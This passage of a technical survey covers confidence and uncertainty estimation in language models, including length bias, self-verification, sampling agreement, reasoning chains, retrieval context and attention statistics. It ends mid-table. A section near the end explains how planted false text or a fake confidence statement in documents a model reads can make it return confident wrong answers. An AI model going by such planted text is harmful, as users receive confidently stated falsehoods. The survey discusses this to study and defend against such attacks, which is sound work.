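In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores changed with output length in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters that translated sentences, summarized news articles and solved school mathematics problems. Uncertainty rose with length when measured by summed log-probability, but fell when measured by perplexity or mean token entropy, even though both of these scores divide by length. Translation quality barely depended on length, so both trends were mostly distortions on that task.

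Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the output length $|y|$, and to keep only what the line doesn't explain:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha|y| + \beta, \qquad u_{\text{adjusted}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

For translation, this requires no graded answers. But long answers are sometimes actually worse, as in mathematics, where harder problems need longer solutions. For such tasks, they fit a second line, $\hat{q}(y) = \delta|y| + \gamma$, to the quality of graded answers and use $u - \hat{u} - \hat{q}$, which restores the part of the trend that reflects real differences in quality.

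The table shows the average change in PRR, the measure on which a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1.

| Score | Translation (Comet quality score) | News summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Word overlap between sampled answers | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

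On the mathematics problems, adjusting the summed score made no difference, probably because its bias was useful there. Long solutions were more often wrong, and the sum gave them low confidence. The averaged scores were biased in the opposite direction and improved most when adjusted. A correction fitted on one task could therefore make the scores worse on another. Correction matters least when all the answers are codes or names of similar length, as in many long-context retrieval tests.

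### Asking the model to check its answer

Another way to use output probabilities is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and take the probability of "True" as the confidence score. Researchers call this self-verification, or P(True). It takes a second run of the model, so it is worth using only if it works better than the scores the first run already provides.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, made that comparison on two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which has questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod ran five models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on both tests, with inputs of at most 256 tokens, and computed the summed and mean token log-probability of each answer option. For each of these two scores, the highest-scoring option was taken as the answer,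 and the confidence was that option's probability after a softmax over the scores of all options. Phalod applied self-verification to the option with the highest mean log-probability.

| Test and model | Mean: AUROC / AURC | Sum: AUROC / AURC | Self-verification: AUROC / AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 / 0.364 | 0.753 / 0.154 | 0.886 / 0.143 |
| ARC, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 / 0.472 | 0.693 / 0.273 | 0.765 / 0.298 |
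| ARC, Phi-2 | 0.547 / 0.427 | 0.693 / 0.233 | 0.759 / 0.275 |
| ARC, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 / 0.722 | 0.533 / 0.724 | 0.463 / 0.751 |
| ARC, TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 / 0.731 | 0.537 / 0.714 | 0.525 / 0.700 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.593 / 0.416 | 0.742 / 0.266 | 0.667 / 0.371 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.611 / 0.488 | 0.634 / 0.508 | 0.548 / 0.543 |
| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 / 0.478 | 0.659 / 0.410 | 0.608 / 0.465 |
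| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 / 0.514 | 0.578 / 0.581 | 0.494 / 0.605 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 / 0.691 | 0.503 / 0.782 | 0.363 / 0.807 |

Self-verification ranked answers best for three of the five models on ARC-Challenge. With risk limited to 10%, it let Qwen2.5 7B answer 46.3% of the questions, against 33.4% with the sum and 0.9% with the mean. On TruthfulQA the sum was clearly better. With risk limited to 20%, it let the same model answer 35.1% of the questions, while each of the other two scores let it answer less than 1%. A model that has learned a misconception may well repeat it when asked to check its answer. Rewording the self-verification prompt raised the AUROC of Qwen2.5 1.5B on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620.

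The mean may have performed poorly partly because of how the experiment used it. Suppose two options have five tokens each and summed log-probabilities of −2 and −7. The softmax gives the better one a probability of 0.99. With the means, −0.4 and −1.4, it gives only 0.73. Averaging pulls the probabilities closer together as the options get longer, so the confidence depends on their length as well as on the model's preference. The mean and the sum can also select different options, so the AURC figures for the sum reflect a different set of answers as well as a different ranking. The results favor the sum for multiple-choice questions, but they don't show which is better for free-form answers.

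### Sampling several answers

A costlier approach is to have the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. If $n_k$ of $N$ answers have the meaning $k$, two common scores are

$$\text{agreement} = \max_k \frac{n_k}{N}, \qquad \text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \ln \frac{n_k}{N}$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. They used a second model to group the answers, placing two together if each implied the other. This version of the formula uses only the number of answers in each group. If six of ten answers give the code 4821 in any wording, three give 7350 and one reports no code, agreement is 0.6 and semantic entropy is 0.90.

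A similar-sounding score, Monte Carlo sequence entropy, averages the negative log-probability of the sampled answers:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(y^{(i)} \mid x)$$

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) point out in *The Cost of Reasoning* that confidence computed from output token probabilities doesn't directly measure disagreement between answers. Ten contradictory answers can all have high probabilities once the model has reasoned its way to each of them, and the score will then indicate confidence.

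In the example, the semantic entropy of 0.90 equals the entropy of the first token because the three replies start with different tokens. In such cases, sampling ten answers mostly re-estimates a distribution the model has already computed. Gabriel and Wang tested how far this holds for factual questions with short answers. They gave three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, two sets of trivia questions, without any documents. They then compared first-token confidence with the share of ten sampled answers that had the same meaning as the model's main answer.

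First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning and 0.700 for asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Its lead over agreement in meaning was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is safer to conclude that the two are about equally good. Combining them raised AUROC by only 0.021 on average. First-token confidence also needed about one eleventh as much generation. Answer length explained at most 6.5% of the variation in first-token confidence.

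These models were instruction-tuned, so sharpened probabilities can still rank short answers well. However, the study did not test the summed log-probability or answers drawn from a text.

Müller and colleagues reached a different result with long answers. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. The questions were short but the responses averaged from 286 to 2,403 tokens, depending on the dataset. The second part of their study compared four scores on identical responses from instruction-tuned and reasoning models:

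- Stated confidence clustered around a few high values and had almost no relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models.
- P(True) was close to 1 for many models, whether the answer was right or wrong.
- Claim-conditioned probability, which multiplies token-level confidences after grouping alternative tokens by meaning, shrank toward zero on long responses.
- Agreement between the final answers of ten responses rose with accuracy across model families and datasets.

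The researchers tested calibration, and a product of token probabilities is by definition useless for that because it shrinks toward zero as answers get longer. It might still rank answers of equal length. The results for agreement are more informative because they held in long, multistep responses, where the first token carries little information about the conclusion.

If the model makes the same mistake in every sample, for instance by following the same rival statement, all ten answers will agree and the agreement score will be at its maximum. Ten samples also allow at most ten values of agreement, so many questions can tie. If all ten answers agree on half of the questions, no threshold on agreement can select the most reliable tenth, and the system needs a second score to break the ties. The software can reuse the key-value cache of a long input for every sample, so the extra computation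 is mainly in generating the answers. Grouping the answers to measure agreement is easy for numbers and much harder for paragraphs.

Paragraphs raise a further difficulty, because one score has to cover many claims. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) note that a model giving Amelia Earhart's nationality, profession and date of birth in one sentence may be unsure only of the exact day. Their method splits a response into single claims, scores each one, and replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones, such as the year of birth alone. Across five models and two tests of factual writing, replacing doubtful claims reduced AURC by up to 36% compared with deleting them. The main experiments used the model's stated confidence, but the method would work with any score for a single claim.

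### When reasoning comes before the answer

Many current models write a chain of reasoning, often thousands of tokens long, before the final answer. The probabilities of the answer tokens then depend on the reasoning as well as the input. If the reasoning ends with "so the code must be 7350", the model only has to copy the number, so its tokens will have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning took the code from the wrong sentence in the input. Models often reach their final answer well before the reasoning ends. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five reasoning models produced 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first arriving at their final answer.

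In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning on short multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 90.5% to 97.7% but reduced the AUROC of its answer-token probability from 0.86 to 0.77. For a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 87.9% and AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. In larger experiments with eight detection methods, AUROC fell in 440 of 768 settings. Methods that compared several sampled answers were less affected than the rest.

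Reasoning can improve selective answering even when it lowers AUROC. Calculated from Llama's accuracy and AUROC on ARC-Challenge, AUGRC is 0.017 without reasoning and 0.005 with it. Averaged over coverage, the system would return about a third as many wrong answers with reasoning, because the model makes far fewer errors, although the score is worse at identifying those that remain.

Welch and colleagues tested the cause. Their models answered questions about images, so the results may not fully apply to text. On one set of questions, the PRR of the summed score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. The researchers then hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the probability of the same answer. PRR rose to 0.475, compared with only 0.210 when they hid an equal number of random tokens. Most of the loss therefore occurred because the model had already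 written the answer in its reasoning.

Agreement between ten samples usually became a better confidence signal with reasoning. On MathVista, a test of mathematics problems with images, its PRR rose from 0.345 to 0.684, while the summed score's PRR fell from 0.432 to 0.219. Pet breeds were an exception: reasoning didn't help the model identify them, and the PRR of agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

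The effect also varies between models. Müller and colleagues found that the answer probabilities of gpt-oss and Magistral collapsed after reasoning, while those of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed spread out. But Cheng and colleagues saw entropy fall sharply in their DeepSeek model, so knowing a model's family is not enough to predict whether its answer probabilities will remain useful.

A model's confidence during its reasoning can be higher when its final answer is wrong. In *ThinkRouter* (2026), reasoning that led to a wrong answer mostly contained fewer low-confidence steps than reasoning that led to a right one. The models in that analysis passed blends of several tokens from step to step instead of ordinary text.

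The method DeepConf scores ordinary reasoning text. It defines the confidence at each token as

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_t^{(j)}$$

where $p_t^{(1)}, \dots, p_t^{(k)}$ are the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens. The value is high when one token has almost all the probability, since the others then have very negative logarithms. DeepConf averages $c_t$ over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the score of the whole chain.

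In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested this score on 500 short mathematics problems from MATH500 and GSM8K, with 16 chains per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Among chains for the same problem, the score had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K. Preferring shorter chains did better on MATH500 (0.715) and about as well on GSM8K (0.636). With the effect of length removed, the score's AUROC fell to about chance on both benchmarks (0.486 and 0.520).

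This is partly because a longer chain has more windows in which the average could be low. Confidence drifts slowly, so even a long window doesn't smooth out the dips. When Mallappa extended the same MATH500 chains from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest average fell by 0.74, but by only 0.15 when the tokens were shuffled. DeepConf's developers reported gains with much larger models and harder problems, which this experiment doesn't rule out. It also compared attempts at the same problem, whereas a gate compares answers to different questions. Anyone who scores reasoning this way should still check that the score adds information beyond the token count.

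## How text in the context raises or lowers output confidence

When a model answers a factual question from memory, low output confidence often means that it hasn't learned the answer well, so several candidates share the probability. When the input contains text to answer from, the probability also depends on how easily the model can copy an answer from that text, whether or not the answer is right. A confidence score that works well for answers from memory may therefore fail when the answer has to come from a document.

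*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) tested this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and adds them to the input. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B answered 3,000 questions from each of three sets of short factual questions. The inputs were short because Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens. The table shows average uncertainty on one of the sets, PopQA. Predictive entropy, another name for Monte Carlo sequence entropy, is computed here from ten sampled answers. EigV estimates how many different meanings those answers have.

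| Model and score | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, predictive entropy | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, EigV | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, predictive entropy | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, EigV | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Adding any document to the context lowered uncertainty, even one unrelated to the question. Mistral's average EigV, an uncertainty measure, was the same with an irrelevant document as with a relevant one.

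### Five axioms for uncertainty

Soudani and colleagues then compared the model's answers to the same question with and without a document, and proposed five axioms for how the document should affect a good score.

| What the document does | What happens to the answer | What uncertainty should do |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | Stays the same | Fall |
| Contradicts the answer | Stays the same | Rise |
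| Contradicts the old answer, supports the new one | Changes from wrong to right | Fall |
| Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Changes from right to wrong | Rise |
| Has no bearing on the answer | Stays the same | Stay about the same |

Suppose the question is where Manchester United play and the document names Old Trafford. A model that answered "Old Trafford" without the document should become more confident when given it, while a model that still answers "Wembley" with the document should become less confident. The axioms assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself.

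The scores mostly moved in the required direction when the answer was right, but they failed when it was wrong, because uncertainty fell on average even if the model had kept a wrong answer or switched to one. The next table shows the share of cases in which each score moved in the required direction, for Llama 2 on PopQA with documents from a neural search engine. Eccentricity, like semantic entropy and EigV, measures how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. The figure after each arrow includes the researchers' proposed correction.

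| Score | Right answer kept | Wrong answer kept | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 66% → 69% | 42% → 40% | 88% → 89% | 38% → 40% | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 72% → 78% | 32% → 32% | 94% → 94% | 29% → 41% | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EigV | 55% → 83% | 7% → 25% | 93% → 97% | 21% → 33% | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Eccentricity | 52% → 79% | 7% → 22% | 87% → 95% | 18% → 36% | 0.62 → 0.71 |

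EigV and eccentricity did worst on wrong answers, probably because a document pulls all ten samples toward the same answer. The evidence is weaker for wrong answers that the model kept, because the test counted all of them as contradicted without checking that the document contradicted them. None of the seven scores showed a statistically significant drop in this group when the documents were chosen for their relevance. The evidence is firmer for answers that changed from right to wrong, where semantic entropy fell significantly, from 4.83 to 3.69, even with those relevant documents.

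Irrelevant documents usually raised uncertainty when the answer stayed the same. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's predictive entropy rose from 0.87 to 1.16. The averages in the first table are lower because they also include answers that changed. On PopQA, predictive entropy barely changed for unchanged answers (0.90 to 0.91), so the overall drop must come mainly from questions on which the irrelevant document changed the answer. In those cases the model was more confident in its new answer than in the old one. Scores that weight each token by its importance to the meaning came closest to satisfying this axiom on Llama 2. On Mistral, every score satisfied it on PopQA but not on the other two datasets.

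The proposed correction multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by a factor that depends on the document:

$$u_{\text{adjusted}} = (k_4 - k_1 E - k_2 R_1 - k_3 R_2)\,u$$

$E$ measures how closely the two answers agree in meaning, $R_1$ how well the document supports the answer the model gave without it, and $R_2$ how well the document supports the answer given with it. All three range from 0 to 1. The best version uses MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, to compute $R_1$ and $R_2$, and sets $k_1$ to $k_4$ to 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. The correction multiplies uncertainty by 0.2 to 0.3 if the document fully supports the answer given with it, and by 1.15 to 1.2 if the document doesn't support that answer at all.

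With MiniCheck, AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.10 for all four scores on all three datasets. Since $k_3$ is much larger than $k_1$ and $k_2$, most of the gain comes from checking whether the document supports the answer. The correction doesn't reliably fix the problem with wrong answers. On the Natural Questions set, predictive entropy rose for 48% of kept wrong answers without the correction and 37% with it, even though AUROC improved from 0.65 to 0.70. The system also has to answer every question a second time without the document and run the fact-checking model.

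Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, score the passages instead of the output. They train a small model to predict how useful each passage is to a particular, larger question-answering model. The training target is the average of two numbers, one for whether the question-answering model answers correctly from that passage alone and one for how strongly the passage supports the answer. The highest predicted usefulness among five retrieved passages becomes the confidence score. On six sets of short questions, this score matched or beat methods that need more computation because they sample several answers. However, because the method scores passages separately and keeps only the maximum, a second passage that contradicts the best one doesn't lower the score.

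### How copying affects entropy

Confidence can also be too low when a model correctly copies an answer from the text, such as the river's code, 4821. *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) traces this to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in the input.

1. After the model produces "48", an induction head finds the earlier "48" in the text, attends to the token that followed it and copies that token, "2".
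2. This raises the probability of "2" and lowers the entropy.
3. The same heads also activate entropy neurons, units in the last layer that add a large vector to the hidden state while favoring hardly any token over another.
4. The model then rescales the hidden state to a standard size. Since the added vector takes up part of that size, the scores of all tokens shrink toward each other, and entropy goes back up.

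For example, if two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the softmax gives the first a probability of 98%, and the entropy is 0.09. Halving the scores to 2 and 0 lowers the probability to 88% and raises the entropy to 0.37, though the same token still ranks first.

The researchers tested these links on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. For correct answers with strong induction activity, they replaced the output of five induction heads with its average value. This lowered the answers' probability and raised entropy more than doing the same to five random heads. The entropy neurons also became less active. Disabling 30 entropy neurons lowered entropy, while disabling 50 random neurons had almost no effect.

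These experiments support both paths from copying to entropy. Disabling the induction heads raised entropy overall, so the heads must lower entropy directly by more than they raise it through the entropy neurons. The experiments don't show that the effect through the entropy neurons is strong enough to cause most of the false alarms on correct answers.

INTRYGUE corrects for this path by lowering the entropy score when induction heads are active. An inactive head tends to rest its attention on one uninformative token, such as a line break, throughout the answer. The method measures this with a sink rate:

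$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{w_j}\sum_i \alpha_{i,j}$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from answer token $i$ to token $j$, and $w_j$ is the number of answer tokens that can attend to $j$. With $k$ induction heads and an answer of $L$ tokens, the uncertainty score is

$$\mathrm{INTRYGUE} = f(s_1,\dots,s_k)\cdot g(H_1,\dots,H_L)$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy at token $t$. One version uses the minimum for $f$ and the maximum for $g$, and the other uses the mean for both. An answer with an entropy of 0.90 and a sink rate of 0.2 gets a score of 0.18, while one with an entropy of 0.50 and a sink rate of 0.8 gets 0.40. Entropy alone would withhold the first answer before the second, and INTRYGUE reverses that order.

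Kuleshova and colleagues evaluated INTRYGUE on six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters and four tasks: long answers from web passages (MS MARCO), news summaries (CNN/DM), one-sentence summaries (XSum) and conversational question answering (CoQA). They ran Llama 2, which has a short context window, on all four tasks, so these inputs were also short. The table gives AUROC for Mistral 7B, using the better version of INTRYGUE for each task.

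| Task | Median answer length | Mean entropy | Maximum entropy | INTRYGUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 93 words | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| CNN/DM | 90 words | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| XSum | 43 words | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| CoQA | 4 words | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

INTRYGUE's clearest gains were on MS MARCO. On other datasets, many differences were no larger than the variation between runs, which was typically 0.03 to 0.08. With the more recent Qwen3-8B, for example, INTRYGUE scored 0.68 on XSum against 0.67 for maximum entropy. It can also raise more false alarms when a correct answer involves no copying. Among yes-or-no answers on CoQA, its false-alarm rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 43%, against 31% for mean entropy. The method may work better on questions that ask for a code or name from a long text, because the answers depend on copying, but the evaluation included no long inputs.

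INTRYGUE measures whether the model is using the text, not whether the text is true. Kuleshova and colleagues warn that it will report low uncertainty when a model copies its answer from a false document.

### Misleading text and confident errors

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) studied how false text affects accuracy and confidence. They took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, and had another model rewrite the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the correct passage and the false passage.

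The models answered most questions correctly nearly every time when given correct passages, and incorrectly nearly every time when given false ones. For questions that a model mostly answered correctly from memory but mostly got wrong with the false passage, uncertainty stayed low or fell in all three models, although a useful score would show more uncertainty after such a change. The effect was strongest in Gemma 3 12B and modest in Fanar 9B.

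In one example, Qwen2.5 7B was asked who the US president was. Without any context, its top token was "Joe", with a raw score of 30.6, and the runner-up scored 25.9. When the context included a sentence claiming that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the first token of "Oliver" scored 45.3 and the runner-up 32.0. A softmax over the five reported tokens gives the top one a probability of 98.4% without the context and more than 99.999% with it.

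The main experiment measured uncertainty from raw scores like these, not probabilities, and used only the most confident tokens in each answer. It also included only questions on which the false passage had misled the model. The results therefore show that confident errors occur, but not how well output confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones when some passages are true and others are false.

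This is a security problem for selective answering because someone who can edit a web page, shared file or contract that the system reads can plant a wrong answer without access to the model. If the model copies that answer confidently, the gate will return it, and sampling more answers may not help. The correction proposed by Soudani and colleagues could make this worse, because the fact-checker would mark the answer as supported by the planted text, and the correction would then cut the answer's uncertainty by 70 to 80%.

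In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, however, the false passage replaced the true one. Text planted in a long document would often appear alongside the original evidence. The model might then split its probability between the two answers, which would give the gate some warning. That warning would be weaker the more strongly the model favored the planted answer.

### Irrelevant text and apparent uncertainty

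Text that only adds noise has a different effect. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested eight retrieval methods, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, on a benchmark they built from eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which returns a set of options large enough to include the right one about 90% of the time, so a larger set means more uncertainty.

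One experiment added ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each method had retrieved. On ODEX, a set of short Python problems, this lowered accuracy with ordinary retrieval only from 86% to 85%; the model already answered 88% correctly without documents. On LCA, where the model must match a code change to its description, accuracy with ordinary retrieval fell from 76% to 22%, about the same as with no documents (21%). LCA has only 82 test questions, but sampling error can't explain a drop that large. Accuracy also fell on DialFact, which asks whether documents support claims made in conversations.

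Uncertainty rose along with errors on LCA and DialFact, but this doesn't show that token probabilities fell when the model went wrong. Uncertainty here is the size of the conformal prediction sets, not the model's own confidence. If a model gave 99% of its probability to a wrong option on most questions, conformal prediction would still have to return large sets to include the right option 90% of the time. Some of the link between low accuracy and high uncertainty therefore comes from the measure itself.

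Nguyen and colleagues also gave the model false information about its own confidence. They ran the model once, swapped the probability of its preferred option with that of a less likely one, and put the altered figures into the prompt. The documents and answer options stayed the same. With ordinary retrieval, accuracy fell from 76% to 67% on LCA and from 40% to 29% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. An attacker might therefore be able to change an answer by planting a false confidence statement, without adding any other false information.

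When a further experiment increased the number of retrieved documents from 10 to 500, the Fusion method's accuracy on LCA fell from 82% to 68%, and its average set grew from 2.19 to 2.48 options. Fusion cuts the combined documents to 4,000 tokens, so the larger search changed which documents reached the model but did not test longer inputs.

### Confidence at longer input lengths

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used much longer inputs, putting 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of unrelated mathematics and science problems. All five reasoning models they tested wrote less reasoning. On olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876 and accuracy from 73.8% to 64.0%. Mathematical lemmas and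 proofs had much the same effect as Shakespeare, so the added text doesn't have to be from an unrelated field.

With the added text, most of the reasoning the model dropped was checking. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 698 tokens with the text and 797 without it, while its reasoning after that answer shrank by 36%.

To test whether confidence had also changed, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written and removed the last 64 tokens. They put different amounts of irrelevant text before the problem and asked the model to rate its confidence in the partial solution on a ten-step verbal scale. The table shows how often it chose "almost certain", the highest rating.

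| How the model wrote the reasoning | Rated with no added text | Rated with 128 added tokens | Rated with 16,000 added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no added text | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| With long added text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

The irrelevant text made the model more confident, though it can't have improved the solution because the reasoning in each row is identical. The size of the effect depends on how the question is phrased. When the model rated its confidence from 0 to 99, the share of top ratings for reasoning written without added text rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%. The added text also made the model stop sooner. When the model continued the truncated reasoning for 64 tokens, it finished in 46% of cases with 16,000 added tokens and in 21% without them.

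Prompting the model to check again recovered some accuracy, and recovered more when the irrelevant text was removed. Gemma 4 31B solved 67.0% of the olympiad problems with Shakespeare's plays in the input. When the researchers added an instruction to its reasoning to check everything again, accuracy rose to 68.3% with the plays still there and to 71.8% with them removed. A system that asks a model to recheck an answer from a long document should therefore provide only the relevant passage, if the system can find it.

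Rodionov and colleagues directly measured how confidence ratings change with input length, but only for one model on one set of mathematics problems. They recorded the model's stated confidence, not its output probabilities, and did not test how well calibrated the ratings were. These results can't show whether output probabilities shift in the same way. If they do, a threshold chosen on short inputs could let through more errors on long ones.

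Some related work can be mistaken for evidence about calibration at long input lengths. *UT-ACA* (2026) uses an uncertainty detector to decide how much of an 8,000- or 16,000-token input the model should use. It uses "calibration" to mean further training of the detector on task examples, and its reported results are accuracy and the number of tokens used. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) measures calibration against output length, not input length. The gap between mean token probability and accuracy grew from about 0.2 near the start of an answer to more than 0.5 near the end.

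There is much more evidence that accuracy falls as inputs grow. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and finds a median accuracy drop of 10.4 percentage points. Many models also invented answers more often when asked about things the documents never mentioned. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 42% to 54%. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. Performance still fell when the models could attend only to the relevant tokens.

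The effect on calibration depends on how confidence changes alongside these accuracy figures. If a model's average confidence fell by the same 10 points as its accuracy, it would be no more overconfident at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but if its confidence stayed the same, it would overstate its accuracy by another 10 points. Calibration is separate from how well confidence ranks answers, so measuring the effect on selective answering also requires risk-coverage curves at each length.

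## Attention statistics as predictors of failure

A model can give every digit a probability close to 1 even when it copies the river's code from a rival statement. Its attention weights may be more informative, but their usefulness depends on the statistic and on whether anyone knows where the evidence is.

### Entropy, lookback ratio and evidence attention

Let $a_j$ be the weight that one head gives to token $j$. Attention entropy measures how widely the head spreads its attention:

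$$H(a) = -\sum_{j} a_j \ln a_j$$

The entropy of an attention head is zero when one token gets all the attention and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when all $n$ tokens share it equally. This maximum grows with the input, from 6.9 at 1,000 tokens to 11.5 at 100,000. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that the entropy of some heads stays close to zero for every query, while that of others changes from query to query.

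Low attention entropy doesn't mean that a head attends to the right text. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the token "4821" has the same entropy as one that puts 90% on "7350", if they spread the rest in the same way. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), which measured attention entropy at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, includes the same caveat. A model can also fail with almost no change in entropy. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters failed at one version of a counting task and succeeded at another, yet their average attention entropy differed by at most 0.04 between the two.

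The lookback ratio compares attention to the input with attention to the answer so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, define it for each head. With $N$ input tokens and $t-1$ answer tokens already written,

$$\mathrm{LR}_t = \frac{A_{\text{input}}}{A_{\text{input}} + A_{\text{answer}}}, \qquad A_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j, \qquad A_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+t-1} a_j$$

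The ratio falls steeply as the input gets longer, even when the model relies on the input just as much, so a classifier trained on short inputs may not work on long ones. Suppose 1,000 input tokens get 80% of the attention and ten answer tokens get 20%. The average attention per token is 0.0008 for the input and 0.02 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.02), or 0.038. With 100,000 input tokens and the same 80–20 split, it is 0.0004.

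Evidence attention mass is the most specific of these statistics. It adds up the weights on the tokens that contain the evidence, $E$, and averages the total over a chosen set of heads, $\mathcal{H}$:

$$a^* = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}}\;\sum_{j \in E} a_j^{(h)}$$

### Near-copies and unrelated text

Because softmax exponentiates attention scores, a few sentences that resemble the evidence can take more attention away from it than thousands of unrelated tokens. Suppose again that the evidence is one token with a score of 10 and that filler tokens score 0. A token from a near-copy of the evidence might score 9, which gives it $e^{9}$, or about 8,100, times the attention of a filler token.

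| Text around the evidence | Evidence | Near-copies | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 filler tokens | 73% | – | 27% |
| 5 near-copies | 35% | 65% | – |
| 8,000 filler tokens and 5 near-copies | 31% | 57% | 11% |

Deleting the five near-copies would raise the evidence's share by 42 percentage points, while deleting only the 8,000 filler tokens would raise it by 4. But if each filler token scored 4 instead of 0, the filler would cut the evidence's share to 5% even without the near-copies.

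### Length against competition

Liu tested this prediction by measuring attention to the evidence and its effect on the answer in the same runs. The main analysis covers 126,473 trials on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, all with inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Further trials on some of the models used inputs of up to 32,768 tokens.

Each trial presented the same evidence and question in several versions of the input. One had no surrounding text. Another added neutral filler, which was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. A third added competing statements, which were worded like the evidence and gave codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51. Some of these named the river, which made them rival statements. Within a trial, the padded versions were the same length and had the evidence in the same place.

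Liu measured how much the added text reduced the probability of the correct code:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{padded}}}$$

A loss of 0.69 means the probability halved. For Qwen2.5 1.5B at 32,768 tokens, the median loss with random numbers as neutral filler was 0.004, a drop in probability of less than half a percent. With competing statements, the median loss was 4.76, which means the probability fell by a factor of about 117.

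The table covers the shorter inputs. Its last two columns give the share of the variance in loss that a linear fit explains. One fit uses evidence attention, expressed as $\ln(1/a^*)$, and the other uses the logarithm of input length.

| Model | Trials | Mean loss, no rival | Mean loss, one or more rivals | Explained by evidence attention | Explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
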